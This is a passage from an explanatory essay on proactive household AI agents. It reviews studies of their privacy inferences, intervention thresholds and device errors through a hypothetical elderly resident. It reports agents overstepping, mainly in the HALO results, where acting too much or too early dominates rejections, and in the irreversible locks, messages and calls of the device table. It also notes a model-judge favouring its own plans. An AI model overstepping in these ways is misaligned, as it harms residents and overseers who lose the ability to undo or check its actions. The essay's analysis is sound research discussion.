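*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next system, does write some of its own. For the study, twenty volunteers in five cities recorded 92 hours of their lives with a camera and a phone that captured sound, movement and location. They then watched the recordings and marked when they would have welcomed help and what kind. On average, a moment for useful help lasted 2.8 minutes.

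A ProAgent user starts by describing their preferences in a few sentences, such as "I am price-sensitive". Each time the system offers help, it stores the situation, the help it gave and the user's reply. A language model later uses these records to write new personas. One might be that the user doesn't want schedule reminders at a particular bus stop, with the stop's coordinates. The system merges a new persona with an old one if they are similar, and replaces the old one if they conflict.

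Yang and colleagues found that personas unrelated to the present situation made predictions less accurate, so ProAgent recognises objects in view, uses them to guess the kind of place, and retrieves only the personas that fit. All the personas together took up 86 kilobytes.

ProAgent judged the timing of help up to 27.7% more accurately than the baseline systems and gave up to 20.5% less unneeded help. Its F1 score combines the share of needs it catches with the share of its interventions that people wanted. Removing the personas lowered this score by 15.1%, and removing the short record of recent events, which mainly stopped it from repeating itself, lowered it by 21.2%.

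Some of its errors came from understanding what the user was doing but not what they needed. It offered one user price comparisons while they browsed in a shop, but they wanted comparisons only for expensive things such as phones. In Ruth's kitchen, an agent could correctly infer that she is heating milk at two in the morning but wrongly assume that she would like to hear about it.

Neither system would work in that kitchen without changes. Glasses usually have one wearer, so the system knows whose profile to use. A camera on a kitchen wall films everybody, and if the agent mistakes Ben for his mother in the dark, it adds his late snack to her profile. ProAgent's volunteers were also students and researchers with an average age of 24. They needed information such as bus times and prices, so the recordings can't show how well the method would recognise an old woman in difficulty.

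### Facts that nobody disclosed

Suppose the inference is correct. The agent may then hold a fact about someone that nobody in the house ever told it.

In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that sees a specialised diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that someone has diabetes. They argue that the central violation is that the robot created and kept new, sensitive information, not that it saw the objects. It could later act on that information or pass it on.

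An insulin pen in the fridge is almost enough by itself to show that someone in the home has diabetes, and a dinner guest who saw it would draw the same conclusion. But the guest would see the fridge once and might forget about it, while the agent sees it every day and can keep a searchable record. An agent can also find patterns that no guest could, such as more trips to the bathroom at night, a kettle that goes on later each month and fewer phone calls. Each of these means nothing by itself, and nobody would think to hide them.

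Contextual integrity, the account of privacy from the first section, helps explain what went wrong. Ana and Ben may have agreed that the agent could read the hob and the motion sensors to prevent fires. A medical condition is a different type of information, with much stricter norms about who may know it. The agent produced this information without collecting anything beyond what the family allowed, so permission to read the sensors doesn't settle whether it may infer a medical condition from them.

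People can find accurate inferences unpleasant even when they reveal nothing medical. An early user in Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) found Google's Home Brief, an evening summary of camera footage, "pretty accurate". The user still turned off the indoor cameras after the first day, because summaries of what the couple had been doing at home "seemed invasive". The couple presumably already knew what the summaries described, but having a written account of it was new.

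Zhang and colleagues propose that an agent should count the inference itself as a cost. In simplified form, the agent would score each choice as

R(s, a) − λ · C(s, I, a)

Here *R* is the progress that action *a* makes on a task in situation *s*, *I* is what the agent has inferred about the person, and *C* is the privacy loss from making that inference and taking that action in that situation. The weight *λ* is how much this person values privacy compared with help. The agent looks for the behavior with the highest expected total over time. Because *C* depends on *I*, an inference can count as a privacy loss even if the agent does nothing visible with it.

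The agent would learn *C* and *λ* from people's reactions. They might give it an instruction ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), correct it ("That's private") or lower their voices. But people can react only to what they notice. Ruth can tell the agent to mind its own business if it announces that she seems forgetful, but if it silently draws the same conclusion and keeps it, she won't know to object, and the agent learns nothing about the inferences that most need a limit.

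Another problem with the proposal is that the agent forms an inference before it chooses an action, so it has to work out that someone is probably diabetic before it can judge that it shouldn't have inferred this. It could then decline to store or use the result, which would still be very useful. Zhang and colleagues present the scheme as a research agenda and report no tests of it. They also want agents to be able to erase particular inferences in a way that others can verify, since a conclusion may persist long after it stops being true.

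### People who were not there

Owners have also reported incorrect inferences by Home Brief in their homes. One posted a summary in which someone walked into the living room, sat on a recliner and came back later in the evening. The owner said nobody had been home for the whole 24 hours. Another reported that indoor cameras mistook a passing car's headlights for a person moving in the room, and that the system described someone walking a dog across the street as a person on the porch. A third received nightly reports of raccoons that were obviously cats.

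Android Authority collected these complaints from Reddit in October 2025, within weeks of the launch. People who get a wrong summary are more likely to post than people who get an accurate one, so the complaints don't show how often such mistakes happen. Several other users in the same discussion called their summaries "spot on".

A 9to5Google review from November 2025 found a similar mixture of correct and incorrect descriptions after a couple of weeks of use. The system recognised that the reviewer was cooking chicken and identified the make and model of both family cars. But it also reported that the reviewer was loading a bicycle into a car. The object was a disc golf cart, and the reviewer wasn't loading anything in that clip. When the reviewer's wife took out the rubbish, the system said she was putting a package on the porch. It also started calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through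 the job.

The review mainly criticized the system for sounding as certain when its descriptions were wrong as when they were right. It also reported a more worrying test by *The Verge*, in which the system called a shotgun a "garden tool" and did not mention a knife.

An older alert reading "motion detected" would have been correct when the headlights crossed the wall. The system went wrong when it inferred a person from the movement. Describing a visitor on the recliner takes several more inferences of the same kind, and each added detail makes the description sound more like something a camera must have seen.

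Google has changed the feature several times since. In November 2025 it shortened the summaries and stopped describing events in which the camera had detected only motion, according to Android Authority's *Google trims the fat off Home Brief* (2025). Android Authority's *Google Home's latest update wants to solve your biggest smart camera headaches* (2026) reported an update in April 2026 with better event descriptions. In May Google said that it had made face detection more accurate, according to BGR's *3 Cool New Features Your Google Home Just Received In May 2026* (2026). The system now keeps a library of recognised faces and ignores poor images. In June Google added Pet Memory, which stores a pet's name and type so that the cameras make fewer mistakes about it, 9to5Google reported.

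The latest changes came in mid-November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reports that Google's newest wired cameras follow the edges of an owner's chosen alert area more precisely, which should reduce false notifications about passing cars and animals. Descriptions can now also mention sounds.

Those changes address several of the mistakes that users reported, but the announcements don't show how often the current version still reports a visitor who isn't there. Some of the fixes also work by keeping more information about the household. Google's cameras use a library of faces and a description of the dog in much the same way that ContextAgent used personas.

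The new sounds include footsteps, screaming and loud thuds. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the system captures and describes sound only after movement, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has triggered a recording. If Ruth fell outside the camera's view after a recording had ended, the thud alone would not start another.

Users can rate each description with a thumbs up or down and explain what was wrong. But Google offers these features only to adult administrators of the home. If Ana and Ben are the administrators and Ruth isn't, Ruth can't use the app to correct its description of what happened in the kitchen, even though she knows best.

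### How a guess becomes a belief

An incorrect alert may do little harm if someone checks the video and sees the mistake, but the description can remain. Google's Ask Home feature lets people search their recordings by description, so a search for visitors a month later could return the clip of the supposed visitor on the recliner. A search for a gun could also miss the clip in which one was described as a "garden tool".

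A profile can do more damage than a search result because the agent uses it to interpret later events. ProAgent's predictions got worse when its input included irrelevant personas. A false persona about the right person in the right room would pass any test of relevance, and merging similar entries won't remove it if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

Ruth's night could turn into a false belief in this way. Suppose that the kitchen readings look the same on five nights running. At each stage, the agent shortens the record and adds an interpretation:

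| Stage | What the agent stores | What it has added |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Motion in hall and kitchen, hob on at 02:10, then no motion | Nothing |
| Description | "Ruth turns on the hob and leaves it unattended" | That it was Ruth, and that she left |
| Weekly summary | "Ruth wanders at night and forgets the hob" | That she had no purpose, and that her memory failed |
| Profile | "Ruth has dementia" | A diagnosis |

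The description is already doubtful, because Ruth may have been sitting at the table all along. The last row omits the readings, the dates and the doubt, yet the agent can use it to explain why she put her glasses in the fridge the next time it happens.

The agent may also treat five nights as much stronger evidence than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it starts with a 5% probability that Ruth has dementia and assumes that a night like this is three times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't. After one night, the probability rises to about 14%. If the agent treats the nights as independent and triples the odds after each one, the probability reaches about 93% by the fifth.

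But the nights aren't independent. If a new tablet wakes Ruth at two, it will probably wake her at two tomorrow as well. If the tablet caused the first bad night, the other four are hardly surprising and add almost nothing to the case for dementia, though they do make a single bad night a less likely explanation. A language model can make the same mistake without doing this sum explicitly if it reads a summary that lists five worrying nights but omits the months when Ruth slept soundly, which should count as evidence against dementia.

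Many other explanations fit the same data. Ruth may have a sore hip, or be grieving, or have always liked hot milk when she can't sleep. She may get up for the bathroom and then be wide awake. She may have worked night shifts for thirty years. The person in the kitchen may be Ben, or the carer may have moved the motion sensor while cleaning. Even if Ruth is developing dementia, she may have discussed it with her doctor and decided not to tell her son yet.

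More data could help the agent distinguish between some of these explanations. Motion in the bathroom just before the kitchen would suggest one, and a new prescription in the calendar another. But each check would intrude further on Ruth's privacy to find something she hasn't asked the agent to look for. It would be simpler to ask her in the morning whether she slept badly, though she might reasonably not want to discuss it with the agent.

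A more careful agent could store what it observed without a diagnosis, for example "hob on around 02:10 with no motion detected afterwards, five nights, cause unknown". That entry is accurate, and Ruth or Ben could correct it. However, a language model that reads it next week could still infer dementia again. The same could happen if the agent deletes the diagnosis but keeps months of detailed logs.

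A hob that is on in a kitchen where nobody seems to be moving is a possible danger whether Ruth is ill, asleep or reading at the table. Her needs that night might be the same in each case, so the agent could check on the hob to prevent a fire without deciding which explanation is right or drawing a conclusion about her memory.

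## Deciding whether to act unasked

Even if an agent draws no conclusions about Ruth's memory, it must still decide whether to wake someone when the hob is on and no one is moving in the kitchen. The decision depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do. A one-in-ten chance of danger may justify a brief spoken warning, but it would be a poor reason to send an ambulance.

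### Comparing an action with silence

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a simple way to weigh acting unasked against asking first or doing nothing. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they would want to open their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details itself.

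There are four possible outcomes, because the agent either acts or stays silent and the person either needs help or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, *U*, which measures how good it is for the person. If *p* is the probability that they need help, the expected utilities are

acting: p · U(act, need) + (1 − p) · U(act, no need)

silence: p · U(silent, need) + (1 − p) · U(silent, no need)

The cost of a miss, *M*, is how much worse silence is than acting when the person needs help, or U(act, need) − U(silent, need). The cost of a false alarm, *F*, is how much worse acting is than silence when they don't, or U(silent, no need) − U(act, no need). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better when

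p · M > (1 − p) · F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should act when the probability of need is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the agent should act when that probability is above 10%.

Unwanted help and failing to help both do more harm in some situations than in others. In Horvitz's examples, unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and failing to help is worse when someone is in a hurry, which lowers it. Both harms can also increase at once. A voice in the kitchen is more likely to frighten Ruth at two in the morning than at noon, but nobody else is awake at that hour to notice a fire.

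A designer can choose a threshold without weighing how bad each kind of mistake is, but as Horvitz points out, the choice still implies a judgement about this. ContextAgent, the smart-glasses system, uses a cut-off of 3 out of 5, which favours one kind of mistake over the other whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Eight alerts a year

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is real danger in Ruth's kitchen on one night in 500. The agent's detector catches 95% of the dangers and fires on only 2% of safe nights. Over 10,000 nights, this is what happens:

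| | Nights | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| No danger | 9,980 | about 200 | about 9,780 |

Only 19 of the roughly 219 alerts, or about 8.7%, are for real danger. The household would get about eight alerts a year, and on average fewer than one would be real.

The detector has a small error rate on safe nights, but most of its alerts are still false because safe nights outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1. Catching every danger would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false alerts would raise it to 16%.

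Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless question spoken aloud does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. The threshold for speaking is then 1/51, or about 2%, so the agent should speak after an alert. If a needless call to the emergency services does 20 units of harm, the threshold for calling is 20/70, or about 29%, so the agent shouldn't call.

The second result is much less secure than the first. At 8.7%, calling becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 210 times as bad as a needless question, and many people would say that Ruth's death is far worse than that. A figure of 50 makes sense only if most of the dangers are mild, such as a burnt pan. But a household that chose a much higher figure would get about eight ambulances a year, seven of them unnecessarily. If Ruth unplugged the agent after the fourth, it would miss every later danger, so the harm counted for a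 false alarm should include the misses that follow from it.

*M* also differs between actions, because it is the harm that the action would prevent. Turning off the hob prevents a fire but does not help a woman on the floor. A false alarm only leaves some milk lukewarm, so turning it off can be worthwhile even when a fire is very unlikely.

### Asking before acting

Horvitz adds asking to the comparison. Asking usually does less harm than acting by mistake when nobody needs help, but it is usually worse than acting at once when somebody does, because it causes a delay. The agent therefore has two thresholds. It stays silent below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts without asking above the higher one.

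This example keeps the same costs and assumes that asking first costs 10 when the danger is real, because help arrives later. The agent should then ask if the probability of danger is between about 2.4% and 66%, and call without asking only above 66%. If it could only call or stay silent, it should call once the probability reached 29%, so having the option to ask makes drastic action harder to justify.

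Whether Ruth answers is also evidence. Suppose she fails to answer on nine dangerous nights in ten, and on one safe night in five because she has gone back to bed or doesn't feel like talking. If she doesn't answer after an alert, the probability of danger rises from 8.7% to 30%, just above the threshold for calling. If she does answer, it falls to about 1.2%, which is too low to justify another question. The agent would call for help about twice a year instead of eight times, and roughly one call in three would be for a real danger. But it would do nothing on a dangerous night when Ruth said she was fine.

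LookOut did the opposite when a user ignored its question. Its animated character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This suits a program that offers to make appointments, since someone who doesn't reply is probably busy, but in Ruth's kitchen no reply is the most worrying response.

LookOut also did less when it was less certain. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether Ruth has fallen can say that the hob is still on, which is true and useful in either case.

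### Estimating need and acceptance separately

People sometimes need help that they would refuse, and sometimes accept help that they don't need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore built a system that estimates two probabilities, that the person needs help and that they would accept an offer. It intervenes when

p(accept) ≥ F / (F + p(need) · M)

If the need is certain, the threshold is the same as before. The less likely the need, the surer the system must be that the person would accept. When a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, one of the settings the researchers tested, the system needs a 33% chance of acceptance if the need is certain, 50% if the need is as likely as not, and 83% if the chance of need is one in ten.

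The formula multiplies the two probabilities as though they were independent, but Ruth is far more likely to accept help if she is on the floor than if she is warming milk. If she is unconscious, she can't accept help at all, so an agent for emergencies would have to estimate what she would have wanted.

PRISM first makes a quick estimate of the chance of acceptance. It reasons for longer only when that estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, where more reasoning is most likely to change the decision. This happened in about 11% of cases.

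Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a set of records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. A panel of three language models judged whether each offer was needed and welcome, and its verdicts matched those of human volunteers on 89% of a sample. PRISM, using a model with 8 billion parameters, detected 98.9% of the needs for help. False alarms made up 22.9% of its interventions, compared with 50.2% for an earlier model trained for the same task. When human experts judged the offers, PRISM's false-alarm rate was 25.9%.

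These percentages are shares of the system's interventions, not of all quiet moments. Similarly, 91% of the alarms from the detector in Ruth's kitchen are false, even though it goes off on only 2% of safe nights.

PRISM also appears to have rarely stayed silent. Fu and colleagues report that 76.4% of all its decisions were correct. Assuming they calculated this in the usual way, it fits their other figures only if PRISM intervened about 99% of the time and was almost never correctly silent. Its lower share of false alarms would then come mostly from making better offers. That is an improvement, but it wouldn't help much in a kitchen where 499 nights out of 500 are safe.

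The selective reasoning took less computation than reasoning at length every time. Compared with quick estimates alone, it added 20 milliseconds to the system's slower responses instead of 136. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. In the main comparison, 78.8% of interventions were correct with selective reasoning and 75.2% with long reasoning every time. But in the results for different cost ratios, what appears to be the same selective setting scored only 73.1%.

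A more basic inconsistency appears in an appendix, where Fu and colleagues print the threshold formula the wrong way round, so that it rises with need, and describe that version as their code's default. The test results are more reassuring because they match what the correct formula predicts. When the researchers penalized false alarms more heavily relative to misses, PRISM caught fewer needs and a smaller share of its interventions were false alarms.

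An adjustable threshold also depends on well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. With the untrained model's raw estimates, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of needs, while a threshold that varied with need caught only 72% and produced a larger share of false alarms. Further adjustment after training cut the average calibration error for need from 21.5 percentage points to 12.2. An error of that size may be tolerable when the system is offering to fix someone's code. But the estimate for Ruth after an alert is only 8.7%, and an error of twelve points could move it from far below the threshold for waking her to well above it.

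### How often current models go too far

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people judge the interventions of ten recent models. The study simulated digital lives for 50 invented people, with email, calendars, messages, payments and stored files. In each of 400 scenarios, a model saw events up to a certain moment, could search for more information, and then had to decide whether to step in. Twenty annotators marked 8,000 of these responses as acceptable or not and recorded what was wrong with the ones they rejected.

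They also sorted the responses into four levels of intervention:

| Level | What the agent does | Share of responses | Example in Ruth's house |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, observation | Looks things up or does nothing | 10.5% | Goes on checking the sensors |
| L1, attention | Points something out | 69.2% | Tells Ruth that the hob is on |
| L2, preparation | Prepares something without outside effects | 4.2% | Drafts a message to Ben |
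| L3, execution | Changes a commitment or affects the outside world | 16.1% | Sends the message |

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, 30.4%. Annotators most often rejected a response because the model had done too much or acted too early, and one or both of these problems appeared in 61.2% of the rejected responses.

Models that intervene less do not always respond more acceptably. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at the same moments in the same scenarios, with the same annotator. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27.4 percentage points more often than the smaller, older Qwen3.5-9B, and its responses were acceptable 14.4 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its responses were acceptable 14.8 points less often.

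The difference probably depends largely on how often each model was right to stay silent. Across all its responses, nearly half of the smaller Qwen model's decisions to stay silent were wrong, so a model that intervened more had a lot of room to improve on it. Only about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's were wrong. In the matched comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.9 points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 points from fewer acceptable silences. Pei and colleagues caution that neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more, since the models also differ in other ways, including what information they retrieved.

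Gemini 3.8 Flash issued an average of 16.7 commands before correctly staying silent, compared with 14.7 before an acceptable intervention. An agent that stays silent may therefore have read as much as one that intervenes. Reminders were acceptable 59.0% of the time when a model had read the person's files or database records, and 40.8% of the time when it had not. About nine percentage points of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and situations.

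HALO's scenarios include household and family matters, but the models worked from digital records, with no cameras or motion sensors. The annotators came from broadly similar backgrounds, and only one of them judged each response. They also judged each moment separately, so the figures don't measure how someone would feel about repeated interruptions over a year.

### When people welcome an interruption

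Studies of voice assistants offer some guidance on the costs in the formula. *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies in which people used or considered an assistant that spoke first. It found clear benefits only in emergencies and safety-critical situations, and mixed results for everything else.

In *Understanding Circumstances for Desirable Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants: The Proactivity Dilemma*, Zargham, Reicherts and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people using storyboards of everyday situations. Many participants saw benefits in a voice assistant acting unasked, particularly in urgent cases. They also worried that it would intrude, take decisions away from them or interfere when they were with other people.

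The timing of an interruption affects how disruptive it is. A study that collected 3,572 reports from 40 students in university dormitories found that people were more open to a smart speaker's questions during repetitive activities that needed little attention, and less open when they were busy or in a bad mood. Similarly, Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted more time with longer emails before it offered to help. An agent can hold back a suggestion about tomorrow's shopping until the user has finished eating, but it has to give a fire warning immediately.

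In another experiment, six people aged between 20 and 30 each spent about two and a half hours in a small flat with what they believed was a proactive assistant. An operator in another room was actually watching them through four cameras and typing what the assistant said. The operators could control the lights, blinds and television directly, but they always asked first.

The participants wanted the assistant to ask first, even when the right action seemed obvious. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said this was exactly what he wanted, but he wouldn't have wanted the assistant to do it without asking. Another participant, who received a safety warning while cooking noodles, was happy to hear such warnings again, but only when the heat had been on for a long time, not every time he turned it on.

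The participants often refused or ignored suggestions they liked because they didn't need them at that moment, and they wanted to hear similar ones in future. If a system that learns from acceptance treats each refusal as dislike, it will stop making suggestions that people value. The opposite mistake is also possible. In an experiment with a voice assistant for ordering food, participants found unrequested feedback on their choices less appropriate than no feedback, but it made them reconsider those choices more often. An agent could take that reconsideration as a sign that the feedback had succeeded.

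Nobody in the flat complained about the interruptions, which averaged about thirty per session. But the participants were young, had agreed to take part and were alone, so the assistant never had to decide whether to speak in front of a guest or tell a relative what it had observed. Storyboards can cover those situations, but people are then judging an interruption they haven't experienced. Longer trials in real settings can be very small. For *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021), 13 people used a modified Google Home for three weeks. None of this research measures how much a false alarm at two in the morning would harm an old woman.

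### Can the agent understand enough to weigh the costs?

*Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) raises an objection to this whole way of deciding, and measuring the downsides of each option more accurately wouldn't answer it. An agent can assign probabilities only to possibilities that its model of the situation includes. Its confidence may be well calibrated within that model even though the model omits something important.

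Suppose Ruth started taking a new tablet on Monday that makes her dizzy, and the agent has no access to her prescriptions. The agent estimates the probability that she has fallen using data from the months before she started the tablet. Its estimates may have been accurate during those months, but tonight's could be far too low, and the sensor readings would not reveal the problem. The agent may also overlook harm that a message to Ben could do, for example if Ruth goes to the kitchen at night to phone a sister who has quarrelled with him.

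Acting early can hide an agent's mistakes. If the agent turns off the hob whenever the kitchen goes still, no fires will start, and it may record every night as a success. It won't detect the nights when someone was sitting at the table waiting for milk to heat.

Kaur and colleagues argue that the strength of an agent's commitment matters more than its autonomy. An agent may make a suggestion or call an ambulance without being asked, but the call has much larger consequences and is harder to reverse. They propose that the less an agent understands, the more easily people should be able to undo what it does. The agent should also preserve signs that something doesn't fit its model and be ready to stop when they appear.

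HALO provides some evidence that doing less was usually a realistic alternative to actions that overstepped. In 178 of the 238 cases where annotators rejected a well-timed execution because it went too far, another model had produced an acceptable reminder or piece of preparation at the same moment.

The proposal works less well in an emergency, because staying silent can also do permanent harm. If Ruth is on the floor, an hour without help may injure her permanently, while the household can cancel an ambulance that is still on its way. An agent that waited until it fully understood an unfamiliar situation might call for help too late. Kaur and colleagues also give no way to measure whether an agent understands enough, which they list as an open research question.

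The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise thresholds, but an agent in the kitchen still has to choose between acting and staying silent. It can start with actions that are easy to undo and produce new information, such as speaking to Ruth, and take a stronger step if those don't settle the matter. It still has to judge how long to wait, and it may make mistakes in carrying out the action it chooses, which is a further risk that the formula leaves out.

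### When one person pays for another's reassurance

LookOut had a single user, who could set the utilities or thresholds. In a home, an intervention that benefits one person may burden another.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to message Ben after an alert. As before, a miss counts as 50 units of harm. A needless message counts as 1 unit for Ben, who loses sleep, and 10 for Ruth, because her son learns once again that she was up at night. If the agent counts only a needless message's harm to Ben, its threshold is about 2%, and an 8.7% chance of danger is enough to send the message. If it adds the harm to Ruth, the threshold is 11/61, or about 18%, and the agent shouldn't send the message.

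Feedback could easily push the agent towards the lower threshold, since Ben sees the messages and Ruth may not know about them. The imbalance can also make Ruth less safe. If Ben gets tired of being woken and makes the agent less sensitive, he sleeps more while Ruth bears most of the extra risk.

Families already disagree about this kind of information. In one study of proactive assistants, a parent wanted parenting advice only when she asked for it, but wanted to know immediately if her teenager drank beer. The alert would reassure her but reduce the teenager's privacy, a loss that an agent serving only the parent would ignore.

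Adding up the harms to everyone is fairer than ignoring some of them, but it can still produce an arrangement that Ruth would reject. Seven false alarms a year may do the family little harm in total, even if nearly all of it falls on her. Ruth might accept a higher risk of lying undiscovered until morning to keep her nights private. Ben, who would find her, might disagree. The formula works with either person's figures, so the family has to decide whose to use before the agent can apply it.

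The agent can at least make the disagreement matter less often by speaking to Ruth first and messaging Ben only when she doesn't answer. With the same invented figures, Ben would get about two messages a year instead of eight.

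## Mistaken and harmful actions

Once an agent decides to step in, it can still operate the wrong device, choose the wrong setting or misread what is happening in the room. The harm depends largely on what the agent controls. A mistake does less damage if someone notices it in time and can undo it.

Having permission to act doesn't mean an agent's mistakes can be undone, as Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of software agents that change files, databases and public information. The same is true of household agents. A resident may let an agent control both the heating and the front door, but letting a stranger in by mistake is much harder to undo than turning the heating down.

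### What the agent controls

| The agent controls | A possible mistake | Can someone undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and appliances | Turns off the heating on a freezing night | The setting, but not the effects of the cold | Probably, unless everyone is asleep |
| Locks | Opens the door to the wrong person | The lock, but not what the person does inside | Perhaps not |
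| Medication reminders | Reminds Ruth to take a tablet she has already taken | Not once she has swallowed it | Perhaps nobody |
| Purchases | Orders the week's groceries twice | Usually, if the shop cooperates | Yes, from the confirmation or the delivery |
| Messages | Tells a relative that Ruth has fallen when she hasn't | No, though a correction can follow | The relative might, but Ruth may never see the message |
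| Calls to authorities | Calls the police about a harmless visitor | Only until they arrive | Often only when they arrive |

Turning an appliance off is usually safer than turning it on, but not always. To save electricity, an agent might switch off a smart plug that seems idle. This does no harm if the plug powers a lamp, but if it powers the pump of a pressure-relief mattress, the mattress could deflate and leave its user without pressure relief until morning.

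Mistaken medication reminders may be the hardest mistakes in the table to catch, although they seem the mildest because the agent only speaks. Suppose Ruth takes her evening tablet at the sink, outside the camera's view, and the agent then reminds her to take it. The reminder sounds the same as a correct one, and if Ruth trusts the agent more than her own memory, she may take a second tablet. It would be safer for the agent to ask whether she has taken it, although that also relies on her memory.

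Mistaken purchases are easier to correct because they leave a record that somebody is likely to read. But a refund depends on the seller, so it isn't a true reversal. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on software for coordinating several agents, lists payments and external mail among the few operations that cannot be reversed at all.

### PersonalHomeBench and plans that cannot run

An agent can also fail by making a sensible plan that its devices can't carry out. *PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,100 simulated households. A language model expanded a short outline of each home into a full description with residents, preferences, appliances, past events and a current situation, and people reviewed the results. For 100 of the households, the researchers also used video of participants acting out scenes involving health, safety and daily care in real homes.

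Most of the benchmark's 9,168 tasks are questions about a household. In the proactive tasks, the model must either rank the appliance features that would be most useful at that moment or write a plan that coordinates several devices. In an emergency, for example, a plan might start first-aid guidance, notify a carer and shut down a dangerous appliance.

The researchers supplied tools for looking up residents and appliances, searching the household's memories and video, and operating more than 40 smart appliances. They based the appliance controls on public documentation from LG and Samsung.

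Each model wrote plans under two conditions. Without tools, it received the whole description of the household at the start. With tools, it had to find the relevant facts itself, in up to 15 turns. Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured the share of plan steps that could run, meaning that a step named a real tool or feature and supplied well-formed arguments. These are the results for the text-only households:

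| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.664 | 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.698 | 0.413 |
| GPT-4 | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.795 | 0.030 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro played the residents and ranked the models' plans by how useful they seemed. When the models had to use tools, it ranked its own plan first 35.4% of the time, more often than any other model's, although only 3% of the steps in its plans could run. It may have favoured its own style.

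Models usually picked a suitable tool but used it wrongly, for example by entering a resident who didn't exist or an appliance the household didn't own. In the proactive tasks, they often skipped the lookups, which led to fewer visible errors but also to plans that weren't tailored to the household.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the lowest scores probably understate what the old ones could do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its plans after feedback on its mistakes, the share of steps that could be executed rose from 3.0% to 42.8%.

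When a step in an agent's plan can't run, usually nothing happens, which is different from the agent doing something harmful. If the agent sends the hob a malformed command, the hob stays on, as it would have without an agent. But a plan that runs only in part can be worse than no plan. Suppose the agent messages Ben that an ambulance is coming, and then the step that calls the ambulance fails. Ben may wait for it when he would otherwise have called one himself.

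### Noticing the fault and naming the device

Before an agent can act on a household fault, it must notice the fault and work out which device is responsible. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 records of device states, half of them normal. Some records were snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, which might show a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Others were sequences of up to 4,732 changes, in which the model might have to notice that a tap had been running too long. The researchers took normal records from real homes or generated them with GPT-5, and edited normal records to make the abnormal ones.

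Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1 score on snapshots, at 79.3%. F1 reflects both missed faults and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on sequences, at 67.6%. Half the sequences were abnormal, so a detector that flagged every sequence would have scored 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing that, flagging 78.2% of the normal sequences. GPT-5 flagged only 22.2% of the normal sequences but missed just over half of the abnormal ones.

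Ruth's night is a sequence, so the lower scores are the ones that matter for her.

The models were also poor at identifying the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues scored the overlap between the devices a model named and the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match, and the best score on sequences was 0.365. If the system only sent alerts, someone would check the wrong room because of this error. An agent that acts on its own diagnosis might turn off the wrong appliance and leave the faulty one running.

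### Carrying out requests in simulated homes

Models do better when someone tells them what to do. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In one task, the model must turn on the fans and air conditioners in every room with humidity above 60%, except the hallway. The simulator checks whether the right devices end up in the right state and all others stay unchanged.

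Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 85.2% of the tasks when it had to query the home itself and 83.5% when it received a summary of the home in advance. Using tools did not cause the sharp drop in performance that Bharadwaj and colleagues had measured in older models, although the two benchmarks set different tasks.

The models were much weaker at creating automations that run at a set time or when a sensor reaches some state. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at 64.0% of these when it had to query the home, compared with 94.0% for simple commands. This matters for safety because a wrong automation may go unnoticed until it runs months later, when nobody remembers creating it, whereas a wrong command does its damage once, in front of the person who gave it.

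All of these tasks start with an instruction, so the scores don't measure whether a model would choose a suitable action unasked. Larger homes were also harder. With a summary in advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in the most complex ones.

### The same smoke alarm with four causes

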